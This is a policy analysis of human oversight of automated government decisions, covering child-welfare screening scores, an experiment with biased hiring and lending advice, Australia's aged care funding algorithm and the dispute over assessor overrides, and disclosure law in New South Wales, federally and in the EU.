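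The county later discovered that the tool had been calculating some scores from wrong inputs, partly because database queries returned zeros instead of the real values. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. It covered 11,802 reports between January 2015 and December 2017, some of them from before the county introduced the tool. It excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation.

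Workers used the tool, but they followed its mandatory label less often when the label was wrong. Before the tool arrived, they investigated 58% of the reports it would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They investigated 66% of the reports that carried the label on screen, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

The workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Of the reports they investigated in this range, more than half of the underestimated ones led to the family receiving services, compared with 15% of the others. So the workers were apparently finding families who needed help.

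This result is better than Green's review would suggest, though Green mentions the study as an exception. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still hear what the caller said and look at the original records. When the tool wrongly counted a family's history with child welfare services as zero, the worker could still see the correct history. The staff had also learned the job before the tool existed. New recruits who have always had a score may be less able to manage without it, but the study could not test this.

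The study has other limits. It compared workers' choices with a corrected score, which is also a prediction and may be wrong about a child. Most of the errors in the scores were small. Even with good information, workers investigated more than half of the reports wrongly labeled mandatory, so the county could not have relied on them to catch most errors of that kind.

### Professionals with a biased adviser

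*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether people correct a system that discriminates. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in summer 2023. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

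One group of 460 professionals decided without help. Another 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference. Professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided without AI tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that preference but did not reduce bias based on nationality. The generic AI led professionals to discriminate against women and Italians.

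However, the professionals followed both AIs only loosely. When one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always taking the AI's advice, but on average the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it. The researchers concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. They ignored the advice often enough to lose its benefits, but the generic AI still influenced enough choices to make the outcome discriminatory.

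Interviews with 13 participants suggest some reasons. They saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They also wanted clearer instructions on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. An official who signs off subsidy refusals may also lack this feedback, since nobody reports back on tenants who were wrongly refused and never complained.

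The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. That seems fair for the situation tested, but the professionals knew only six facts about each applicant. The generic AI had used the same six, so the professionals had almost no chance to add anything it lacked. The Allegheny workers had the caller's account and the family's full records. This difference probably explains part of the gap between the two results, although the tasks, countries and professions also differed.

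These experiments all used scores, grades or predictions. Checking a summary written by a language model is different because the mistake may be an omission. If the model doesn't mention the tenant's letter about overtime, a careful official could read the summary and find nothing wrong. To catch the omission, they would have to open the file, which takes away much of the time saved. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* adds that people find it harder to tell accurate from inaccurate output as AI systems improve. Officials may therefore not correct a summary as well as the Allegheny workers corrected a score.

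### When sign-off makes decisions less accurate

A simple formula shows how checking can backfire. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that officials catch, and *w* the share of its correct results that officials wrongly change. The net change in accuracy is then:

*e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *w*

The effect of sign-off on accuracy depends on how many errors officials fix and how many correct results they change to wrong ones. In a hypothetical example, a system decides 10,000 subsidy applications and gets 2% of them, or 200, wrong. Officials fix half of these errors, but they also wrongly change 3% of the 9,800 correct results, which adds 294 errors. After sign-off, 194 more applicants have the wrong decision, and accuracy has fallen from 98% to about 96%.

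Better detection alone can't solve this, because even if the officials caught all 200 errors, they would still wrongly change 294 correct results. At the original catch rate, the check would break even only if they wrongly changed no more than about 1% of the correct results.

The result also depends on how good the system is. The next table keeps *c* at 50% and *w* at 3%.

| System's error rate | Errors fixed | Correct results spoiled | Net change per 10,000 cases |
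|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 294 | 194 fewer correct |
| 5% | 250 | 285 | 35 fewer correct |
| 6% | 300 | 282 | 18 more correct |
| 10% | 500 | 270 | 230 more correct |

Human checking reduces errors overall when the system's error rate, *e*, is above *w* ÷ (*w* + *c*), here about 5.7%, and adds errors when *e* is below it, even if the officials are equally skilled in both cases. An agency that improves its software without changing the checking process could cross this threshold without noticing.

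One solution is to check fewer cases. Suppose the system can flag 1,000 applications as uncertain, and these include 120 of its 200 errors. Officials who check only those applications would fix 60 errors and overturn about 26 correct results, a net gain of 34. The other 80 errors would go unchecked, and the tenants affected would depend on the review process. The EDPS recommends that welfare systems pass unclear cases, such as those with conflicting income records, to a person, but it also warns that systems often fail to detect cases they can't handle.

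The formula also shows why the number of overrides is a poor measure of oversight. Some of the guidance in Green's survey treats a decision as solely automated if the person agrees with the algorithm too often. In the first example, officials changed 394 of 10,000 results, and three in four of those changes were mistakes. Judged by overrides alone, they would still appear to exercise much more independent judgement than a team that changed only 100 results, all correctly.

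An agency could measure *c* and *w* directly by mixing test files, some with a planted error and some correct, into officials' ordinary work. Comparing results across groups of applicants would also help reveal selective adherence. The agency would need enough test files for a reliable estimate and would have to ensure that no test decision reached a real tenant.

### What accuracy leaves out

The formula gives every mistake equal weight, which few people would accept. Suppose the system's 200 errors are all wrongful refusals, and the 294 spoiled results are all subsidies granted to people who did not qualify. Leaving aside the cost of the officials' time, sign-off would still be worth having if a wrongful refusal did at least three times as much harm as a wrongful payment. That is quite plausible for a family that could lose its home. If officials instead tended to refuse people whom the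 system had correctly approved, the case for sign-off would be much weaker.

The formula also needs a correct answer to compare with. Whether a tenant's income exceeds the limit has a correct answer, but whether the tenant is in hardship often does not. If the law gives that judgement to an official, the official's reasonable conclusion is what the law requires, so a system can't have a 2% error rate in any straightforward sense. The Allegheny figures have a similar problem, because a worker who declined to investigate a high-scoring report may have had a good reason that the score did not cover, such as a recent investigation.

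Some defenders of human oversight value it for reasons other than accuracy. *Better together* connects oversight with fairness, including accountability and empathy. A tenant who has fallen behind on rent may want somebody to read her letter, understand why, and be able to grant her request. Green accepts part of this argument, agreeing that decisions about ethics and individual circumstances need human judgement. Green also cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm.

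These are good reasons to have an official decide, but they don't justify every kind of sign-off. An official who approves a refusal without opening the tenant's letter shows the tenant no empathy. If the purpose is for people to be heard, the official needs the same time, information and authority as they would to catch errors.

The argument from accountability has a further weakness, because the person who signs is rarely the person who chose the system. Green gives the example of a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The officers should have investigated more carefully, but the department's leaders had given them a tool that, by the chief's own admission, was wrong 96% of the time.

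### Whether agencies should have to prove that oversight works

Green would make agencies prove that oversight works before they rely on it. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions would first have to justify using one at all. It would then test whether people could oversee the algorithm and whether it improved their decisions, first with members of the public in a laboratory, then with the officials who would use it. The agency would have to publish its case and get approval from the public or a democratically accountable body before using the algorithm. It would then have to keep monitoring officials' overrides.

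One of Green's models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. In New South Wales, by contrast, the AI Review Committee can only advise. Walter (2023) makes a recommendation for the EU that is similar to Green's but simpler, that humans should oversee AI only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

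Green would not let an agency use such arguments to keep the software and remove the official from decisions that need a lot of discretion. In Green's view, people should make those decisions alone unless there is good evidence that a trustworthy algorithm helps them. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would let the algorithm do most or all of the deciding, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. This conflicts with the strictest reading of the New South Wales promise, under which a person makes every decision. On the illustrative numbers above, having an official check each income calculation would give more tenants the wrong answer.

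A small council would find the proposal demanding because it can't easily run laboratory trials for each product it buys. Laboratory results may also be misleading, since people may behave differently when a real child or home is at stake. Governments have seldom had to prove that officials decide well without a computer, so a strict test for assisted decisions could protect an unassisted process that is worse. Green partly deals with this by asking whether the algorithm improves on human decisions, which requires the agency to measure human decisions too.

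Still, the main demand is reasonable. An agency that tells a minister or the public that a system is safe because staff check every result is making a factual claim, and test files with planted errors would be a fairly cheap way to check it. If officials decide because the law calls for judgement, or because people deserve a hearing, a low catch rate would not undermine that reason. The agency would then need to show that the official had read what the tenant sent and could have granted the subsidy.

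## Overriding an automated result: aged care assessment in Australia

Assessors in Australia spend up to three hours interviewing older people who need government-funded help at home. Software then calculates a funding level, and since 1 November 2025 assessors have had no authority to change it, even if they think it is wrong for the person. The system is federal, so the New South Wales promise doesn't apply to it, but it shows that a human role offers little protection when people supply the information and can't change the result.

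### From questions to a funding level

The assessor records the person's answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire. It covers everyday tasks such as bathing and cooking, as well as health, memory, safety at home and the help the person already gets. If needed, the assessor also uses one or more of 11 established clinical tests, for example to measure mobility or depression.

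According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026), a classification algorithm then finds the person ineligible, approves basic help under the Commonwealth Home Support Program, or assigns one of eight levels of Support at Home, the program for people who need more. It evaluates how well the person manages everyday tasks, then how far existing help meets their needs, and finally "compounding factors" such as poor sight, incontinence or having several illnesses. The same answers always produce the same level.

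Suppose an 84-year-old woman can no longer shower or cook by herself. Her husband does most of this for her, but her sight is failing and she has started falling. The algorithm puts her at level 5, but the assessor thinks she needs level 6. Mable's *What do Support at Home classifications mean*, a guide from a company that connects people with care workers, lists annual budgets from $10,731 at level 1 to $78,106 at level 8, as of November 2025. Level 6 provides about $8,400 a year more than level 5.

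A second algorithm sets the woman's priority, which affects how soon she gets funding and sometimes how much she gets at first. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home* (2025), people in the urgent category always receive full funding, but others may start with interim funding of 60%. At level 5, that would be about $23,800 a year. The assessor must answer yes or no to whether she needs services urgently, for example because her husband can't go on caring for her or she can't safely leave hospital without help. But this answer is only one factor in the calculation, so a "yes" may not put her in the urgent category.

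The assessor can also write notes, but the algorithm doesn't use them. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* (2026), a report of a Senate hearing, quotes officials who said the notes help the assessor write a support plan. If the assessor notes that the husband has begun leaving the stove on, this may change the services in the woman's plan. It won't change her level or priority unless it also changes one of the scored answers.

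An assessment delegate then formally approves the level. According to the department, section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 sets the criteria for each level so tightly that approving a different level would be unlawful. At the Senate hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, a department official, said the delegate checked that the assessor had completed the tool properly. She also said the assessor's decision was "to run the algorithm" and confirm that the answers accurately described the person.

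In the Revenue NSW case, the law required an official to reach a conclusion, but the software acted without an official doing so. In aged care assessment, by contrast, an official approves every result, but the only real question left is whether the answers are accurate. The system could still pass a test that a person must make every decision, because an auditor checking who decided the woman's case would find a name and a date.

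A promise limited to AI probably wouldn't cover the tool. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing calls the classification algorithm a set of business rules, and the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* also describes it as rules-based. But this description is incomplete. In an October 2025 email among the papers released as the department's *Dot points on override* (2026), an official explained that the compounding factors are regression equations. These formulas combine several factors to estimate a number, and analysts usually fit them to past data.

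The official added that the Rules set out the first two layers of the algorithm but not these equations. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Rules alone determine every level, unless the Rules adopt the tool's own calculation as the required method.

### How assessors lost the override

The tool grew out of a 2021 recommendation by a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, that Australia replace its separate aged care assessments with one process. In 2022 assessors tried an early version on actors playing older people. Atkinson told the Senate hearing that assessors could override the result in that trial. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the department also promised an override in its early guidance. In the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, the government decided to remove the override, well over a year before the change took effect.

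Assessment organisations received the new instructions just before the rules began. The department prepared talking points and answers to likely questions for phone calls to them "on the eve of the new Act". One question, which began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", was how anyone would know that the algorithm was right. The suggested answer was that the department had built it on data from more than 22,000 assessments and would keep reviewing it. Another answer was that assessors could not override results for First Nations people but could use culturally appropriate clinical tests.

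The software still has the override button because assessors need it for other purposes, such as recommending residential care or end-of-life support. An assessor could therefore use it to change the woman's level from 5 to 6 and type in a reason. The manual tells assessors not to do this and delegates not to approve it. The department planned to monitor overrides from 1 November as part of managing the assessment organisations' contracts, but promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first.

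The Rules allow one exception to the ban on changing someone's home support classification. Some older people receive money from a separate disability program and could lose it if they moved to Support at Home. If they prefer the more basic program, the assessor may override the result and choose it. So the drafters could allow for individual circumstances when they had foreseen the problem.

### Complaints and the Senate's bill

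By February 2026 the dispute had reached the House of Representatives, where the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the minister, Sam Rae, whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'", a reference to Robodebt (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating the automated assessments. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called human oversight, transparency and review essential.

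The most worrying complaints concerned people whose health was declining fast. Motor neurone disease can take away the ability to move, speak and breathe within a few years, sometimes much sooner, so an assessment accurate today may soon be out of date. Liao reports that the tool repeatedly underestimated the urgency of such cases. On 3 June the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with the disease.

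HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during a ten-month wait for care. His case shows that even a successful review may come too late for someone his age. A single case can't show how often the algorithm gets priority wrong, or whether faster help would have saved him.

Liao reports 989 requests for review in the roughly seven months since November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. The monthly rate is about ten times what it was. The new program and new law may explain part of the rise, since people had more unfamiliar decisions to question, but probably not all of it.

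By early June the department had finalised 606 of these requests. Reviewers changed or set aside 132 decisions and confirmed 92. People withdrew 215 requests, and the department found that 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers changed or set aside the decision in 22% of all finalised cases, and in 59% of those where they either did so or confirmed it. Earlier, at the Senate hearing, officials had reported about 800 requests, of which they had finalised 181 and changed the decision in 24, or 13% of those finalised.

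These percentages don't measure how often the tool is wrong, because people who ask for a review usually have a reason to be unhappy, while others with a wrong result may be too ill to ask within the 28 days allowed. A reviewer presumably has to follow the same Rules as the original delegate. If so, the 84-year-old woman could succeed by showing that an answer was inaccurate, but not by showing that accurate answers had produced an unsuitable level.

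The Senate passed a bill to restore the override on 2 July 2026, according to The Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The Greens sponsored it with the Coalition, the main opposition group, and Pocock. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026) explains that the bill would have let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. The bill would also have required decision notices to explain how the department had used the tool, and given people assessed since November a right to reassessment if they believed the tool's result was wrong. It did not pass the House of Representatives.

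The government made it easier to correct the inputs instead. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *What's New* (2026) announced that from 29 June a delegate could return a completed assessment for the assessor to fix "administrative or data entry errors" before the delegate decided. Each assessment can be returned only once. Previously, a delegate who found an error had to request a correction within 42 days of the decision, and the person might already have received the wrong result by then.

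The government later added an escalation pathway for complex cases where the level doesn't seem to match the person's needs. Assessors can use it to change the information in the system, but the algorithm still determines the funding. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people deal with aged care services, called this "a sensible approach". It also wanted independent advocates to take part and wanted the government to explain how people could appeal.

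### The case for leaving assessors without an override

The department's best argument is that human judgement had produced very uneven results. Greg Pugh, the official in charge of home support, told senators that people with similar clinical needs had received very different funding depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20–25% of packages under the old home care program were at level four, the highest, but in some jurisdictions the figure was as high as 60%. Some areas may have had older or sicker applicants, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

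The government has limited money for aged care, so if a generous assessor gives one person more than they need, somebody with greater needs may wait longer. Pugh also pointed to $4 billion in unspent funds under the old program as a sign that some people had received too much. That is weaker evidence, because people may also leave money unspent when no local provider has enough staff.

But an algorithm can treat people consistently and still be wrong. If it underestimates the needs of everyone with a particular disease, it will do so equally in Sydney and in a remote town. An override would let one assessor correct this for one person, but patients with less confident assessors would still be underfunded. A better algorithm would help them all, so the department is right to want to fix the rules as well as individual cases, although the woman with the wrong level still needs care in the meantime.

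The new system also relies on human judgement more than the department implies. The tool gives the same level for the same answers, but two assessors may record different answers for the same person. One may decide that the woman can dress herself with difficulty, another that she needs help. Officials said about 24% of assessments took place by phone, and an assessor on the phone can't watch someone get out of a chair. Some of the differences between assessors have therefore moved from the choice of level to the answers, where they are harder to see.

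The department also points to the amount of data behind the algorithm. It ran a live trial in 2023 that produced 22,002 assessments, and refined the algorithm with more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25. This substantial evidence should make the rules better than ones officials had invented. But it doesn't show by itself that the algorithm works well enough for assessors to lose the power to correct it.

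The department commissioned Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, to review whether the trial data were suitable for building a classification system. The firm's opinion was mainly about a system that would work alongside funding assessments rather than determine funding directly. It thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it affect anyone's funding. The review's scope did not include whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

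The trial also collected little data from three clinical tests, two for incontinence and one for depression. Assessors used each test in fewer than 3% of assessments, covering at most about 660 people, probably because most people didn't meet the conditions for taking it. This still leaves less evidence about the people who did.

Liao reports evidence from another Senate hearing that the algorithm was never trialled before it came into use. This doesn't necessarily contradict the department, because its live trial tested the questions and collected answers, which is different from testing what happens when nobody can change the result.

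A comment piece in Aged Care Insite argues that each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. Errors don't always compound, since an overestimate on one test can offset an underestimate on another. The article also points out, more persuasively, that no study has examined how well the integrated assessments predict the services people use or what happens to them afterwards.

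### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors could not replace a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and public information didn't adequately explain how assessors' answers led to a result.

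The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt. The first was that people should be able to have an automated decision reviewed and read a plain-language explanation of it, and that anyone should be able to see the algorithms and business rules. The second was that a body should be given the job of monitoring and auditing such decisions. On 6 October the department had released some information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this, but couldn't yet tell whether independent specialists could use it to recalculate people's results.

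The department replied by citing its trials and its 200,000 assessments. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The objection is fair, since the 2023 assessments took place before the current Act and Rules existed. But it doesn't make the data useless, because new legislation doesn't change how much difficulty a person has with tasks such as bathing.

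The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or establish how often they were wrong. MND Australia, a charity that supports people with motor neurone disease, was therefore partly right when it warned in April, in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), that an inquiry into complaints could miss the central issue if it didn't examine the algorithm itself.

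The critics can't supply an error rate either. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results. Its members earn more when their clients have larger budgets, but the examples could still be accurate. Even if they all are, they were collected because they looked wrong, so the government can't use them to work out whether the tool fails one person in 20 or one in 1,000.

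The finding of unreasonable administration doesn't depend on that number. If the woman's result is clinically inappropriate and nobody with access to her file may change it, the system has failed her even if it rarely makes mistakes. The number matters more for choosing a remedy, because a general override costs more and is harder to justify if the algorithm is usually right.

The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute a decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its escalation process for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of how the system sets levels and priorities.

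### Three ways to change a result

Australia has considered three designs. Under the current one, assessors can correct the inputs and run the algorithm again. Under the government's plan for 2027, someone can replace the result in exceptional cases. Under the third, which the Senate wanted for results that were too low, qualified staff can replace the result whenever their clinical judgement differs. The table shows how each design would probably deal with problems in the woman's case.

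| What went wrong | Correct the inputs | Override in exceptional cases | General clinical override |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assessor recorded that she showers alone, but she can't | Fixes it | Correcting the answer is enough | Correcting the answer is enough |
| Her answers are accurate, but she has a rare disease that is progressing fast | No change | Probably fixes it | Fixes it |
| Her answers are accurate and her condition is common, but the assessor thinks level 5 is too low | No change | Probably no change | Changes it to level 6, rightly or wrongly |

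Correcting inputs affects consistency least, because two people with the same answers still get the same level. It also adds little expense beyond staff time and the care that people should have received in the first place. But it can't fix a mistake in the algorithm, and an assessor who disagrees with the result may be tempted to look for an answer to change. If "needs some help" became "needs a lot of help", the woman could reach level 6 on an inaccurate record.

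That would also damage the data the department uses to improve the algorithm. An override with a written reason would leave the original answers intact and show the department where experienced staff think its rules fail. If a hundred overrides all concerned people with the same disease, the department would know which rule to examine first. At the Senate hearing, officials couldn't say how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's result.

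A general override would probably cost the most. Suppose 100,000 people receive a Support at Home level in a year and assessors move 5% of them up by one level. The average step between levels is about $9,600 a year, so the extra cost would be about $48 million, enough to fund 1,200 people at level 5. If the total budget stayed the same, others would wait longer. If assessors could override the result only in exceptional cases, and moved up 0.5% of people, the cost would be about $4.8 million.

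These sums leave out possible savings. Somebody who gets too little help at home may end up in hospital or move into residential care sooner. The Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs' *Support at Home Program* includes the program's effects on both in its terms of reference. An override that gives someone a higher level of support could pay for itself by preventing a fall, but many overrides would not.

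A general override would reduce errors only if assessors corrected more wrong levels than they introduced, as with any human sign-off. Assessors have an advantage because they have spoken to the person and have notes that the algorithm doesn't use. But they may tend to be generous, because they meet the woman and her exhausted husband and not the people whose care her extra funding might delay. The Senate's bill would have reinforced this tendency by allowing staff to correct underestimates but not overestimates.

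Allowing overrides only in exceptional cases limits both the cost and the return of regional differences, but the result depends heavily on what counts as exceptional. If officials define it with a list of diseases, they will leave out conditions they haven't thought of, as the original designers did. The Ombudsman's test of "clinically inappropriate" is more flexible and still requires a clinical reason. The "best interests" part of the recommendation is harder to limit, because extra funding is in almost anyone's best interests.

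The Ombudsman's approach could work with some controls. The law could let a delegate raise or lower a level on clinical grounds and require written reasons. The department could publish override rates by region and have a second clinician check a sample, more often where the rates were unusually high. A delegate could then help the woman without returning to a system in which the number of top-level packages depends on who does the assessing. The overrides would also be evidence of how often clinicians think the algorithm is wrong, though not proof that they are right.

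The government plans to start its exceptional-circumstances route in January 2027, and the independent review's report is due to be published later in the first half of that year. Officials will therefore have to decide which cases are exceptional before they know how well the algorithm handles ordinary cases.

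## Telling people that a system was used and how it decided

An official who can change a wrong result usually needs someone to point it out, and the person affected is often best placed to do so. Take the tenant whose one-off overtime payment pushed her over the income limit for a rent subsidy. If the refusal letter doesn't mention that a program read her payslips, she will probably assume an official read them and decided she earns too much. She may give up, or write a long letter about hardship when she only needed to correct one figure.

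A right to a review is of little use to someone who can't tell what went wrong. The NSW Ombudsman argues that people need to know about automated decision-making to use their review rights, and that oversight bodies need to know about it too. The Ombudsman also thinks that if an automated decision materially affects someone's rights or interests, that person is entitled to know what part the system played, even if they don't want to complain.

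### Four kinds of disclosure

A government can publish a register of its systems, tell people when a system was used in their case, give reasons for individual results, or disclose a system's rules or code. The table shows how each of these applies to the tenant.

| Disclosure | What she could learn | What she could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | The department uses a program to assess rent subsidies | Not much in her own case, though a tenants' group could ask how the department tested the program |
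| Notice in her case | A program assessed her application, and whether an official checked it | Ask an official to look at her payslips |
| Reasons for her result | The figures and the rule that led to the refusal | Find the wrong figure and correct it |
| Rules or code | How the program treats every application | Show, probably with expert help, that the program misapplies the law |

A tenant with a mistake in her file benefits most from being told the reasons for the decision. But if the program counts everyone's one-off payments because its designers misread the law, she can't tell from her decision letter that other tenants have the same problem. To find that error, someone has to compare the program's rules with the law.

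### What New South Wales agencies have to disclose

In March 2024 the NSW Ombudsman wrote that state agencies had no express duty to report their use of automated decision-making, either on their websites or when giving reasons to the person affected. But a few months earlier the state's information access regulator, the Information and Privacy Commission NSW, had said in its *Inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023) that agencies already have to notify citizens when they use machines to help make decisions. It based this on the Government Information (Public Access) Act, the state's freedom of information law, which requires each agency to publish a guide describing how its functions, particularly its decision-making, affect the public.

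The Ombudsman's view is easier to defend, because the provision doesn't mention computers. The regulator has since acknowledged that the Act doesn't explicitly cover AI or automated decision-making, but still thinks agencies should consider including them. A general guide on a website is also very different from a notice in a refusal letter.

Few agencies use the guides for this purpose. The Information and Privacy Commission NSW's *Desktop Review of Documented AI or ADM Use within AIGs and PMPs* (2025) covered the websites of 119 state bodies, councils and universities, which consultants examined in May and June 2025. The commission chose these bodies partly because there were signs that they might be using AI or ADM. Only 3% referred directly to either in their guides, and none described how it affected the public.

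A tenant can also apply for information herself, and she has an enforceable right to what the agency holds unless there is an overriding public interest against disclosure. But the right covers only existing records. In *Ooi v NSW Ministry of Health* (2023), a case about COVID data, the state's tribunal found that an agency doesn't hold digital information if it would have to process data to create it. So if the subsidy program saved only the word "ineligible", the department may have no explanation to give her.

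### The tenant who asked how her subsidy worked

In *O'Brien v Secretary, Department of Communities and Justice* (2022), a social housing tenant wanted to know how the department had calculated her rent subsidy and how she could verify the calculation. A private company, Northgate Public Services, had created and ran the software. Information and Privacy Commission NSW's *Case Summary on Automated decision making and access to information* explains that the department gave her some information but not the algorithm, software specification or source code. The department argued that Northgate held these and owned the intellectual property.

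Section 121 of the Act is meant to stop outsourcing from blocking requests like this one. An agency that pays a company to provide services to the public on its behalf must keep a contractual right to immediate access to certain records. The agency then counts as holding those records, so the public can apply for them. But the contract doesn't have to cover information that would put the company at a "substantial commercial disadvantage" in relation to the agency.

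Holding Redlich's *NSW Government Bulletin* (2022) reports that the tribunal relied on this exception to uphold the refusal. If the department had the algorithm, it might no longer need Northgate. The dispute began in 2019.

The disadvantage to the company was therefore that a customer might learn to do the calculation itself. That seems a poor reason to leave a tenant without an explanation, but the tribunal was applying an exception that Parliament had written. Under that exception, nobody had to weigh the tenant's interest against the company's, because the public interest test applies only to information the agency holds. The Information and Privacy Commission NSW noted that neither the department nor the housing provider could get the information, and concluded that the tenant had no explanation and no way to challenge the result.

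Still, source code might not have helped her much. Most tenants would need a worked calculation and the income and household details that the program used to check a subsidy. The department could have required Northgate to supply both for every tenant without handing over the software.

Another case from 2022, *Ireland v Central Coast Council*, shows that people can sometimes get a partial explanation under the law. A retired civil engineer who wanted to develop his land asked for the calculations behind two flood depths, 0.2 and 2.1 metres, which the council had obtained from purchased software. The tribunal accepted that the council didn't hold the engineer's plan he had also asked for, but ordered it to give further reasons that might help him understand how the software had reached its result. Unlike most applicants, he already knew how engineers calculate flood depths.

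### The federal duty from 10 December 2026

From 10 December 2026, the federal Privacy Act requires organisations to disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The Act covers federal agencies, businesses with an annual turnover above $3 million and some other organisations, but not New South Wales government departments.

The *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), from the federal privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), lists three conditions for the obligation to apply. The organisation must have arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it. It must be reasonable to expect the decision to significantly affect somebody's rights or interests. The program must also use that person's personal information. Favourable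 decisions, refusals and failures to decide all count.

The regulator, the OAIC, announced its final guidance on 30 September 2026 in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that even a spreadsheet with automated formulas can be a computer program under this guidance. Having a person approve the result doesn't necessarily exempt an organisation. It depends on how much that person relies on the program and whether they can override it. According to the OAIC's *APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information* (2025), the duty also applies to systems set up before December if the decision comes afterwards. The duty is therefore much broader than the New South Wales promise, which covers only AI that decides alone.

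Organisations have to publish far less. Their privacy policies must list the kinds of personal information their programs use, the kinds of decisions the programs make alone, and the kinds in which they play a substantial part. The federal aged care department, for example, would presumably have to disclose that a program uses health information to help set funding levels. An 84-year-old applicant could learn from the policy that software was involved, but not that somebody had wrongly recorded that she can shower alone.

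The duty gives people no right to contest a decision or request information, and organisations don't have to notify anyone directly (Allens, *Automated decision making transparency*, 2026). The applicant would have to think of reading the privacy policy to find out that a system was used. A Western Australian rule due to start on 1 July 2026 goes further by requiring the organisations it regulates to notify people of significant automated decisions, explain on request how they use ADM, and let people ask for human intervention.

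Federal agencies already have a separate duty, under freedom of information law, to publish the rules and practices they use in decisions affecting the public. For OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, staff searched the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to use automated decision-making (ADM), to test whether an ordinary person could find out with a simple search if an agency used it. Four agencies disclosed that they used ADM, nine mentioned it without confirming that they did, and ten didn't mention it in the information they must publish. None had published a policy on ADM. A simple search therefore couldn't establish whether 19 of the agencies used ADM, though some of them may have had nothing to disclose because they had never used their authority.

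The same law offers an unusual protection against unpublished rules. An agency must not apply such a rule to somebody's disadvantage if they could lawfully have avoided that disadvantage by knowing about the rule. Suppose a federal program counts all pay as regular income unless the applicant ticks a box for one-off payments, and the agency has never published this rule. An applicant who missed the box could argue that the agency can't hold the rule against her, but she would first have to discover that it exists.

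### Explanations in Europe and a register in the UK

European law gives people a stronger right to an explanation of their own result. Under the GDPR, they can request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer asked how the check worked.

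The EU Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 (case C-203/22) that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula would not be enough. The judges suggested that a company might explain how far the result would have changed with different personal data. If the company claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the two sides' interests, a step nobody had to take in O'Brien's case.

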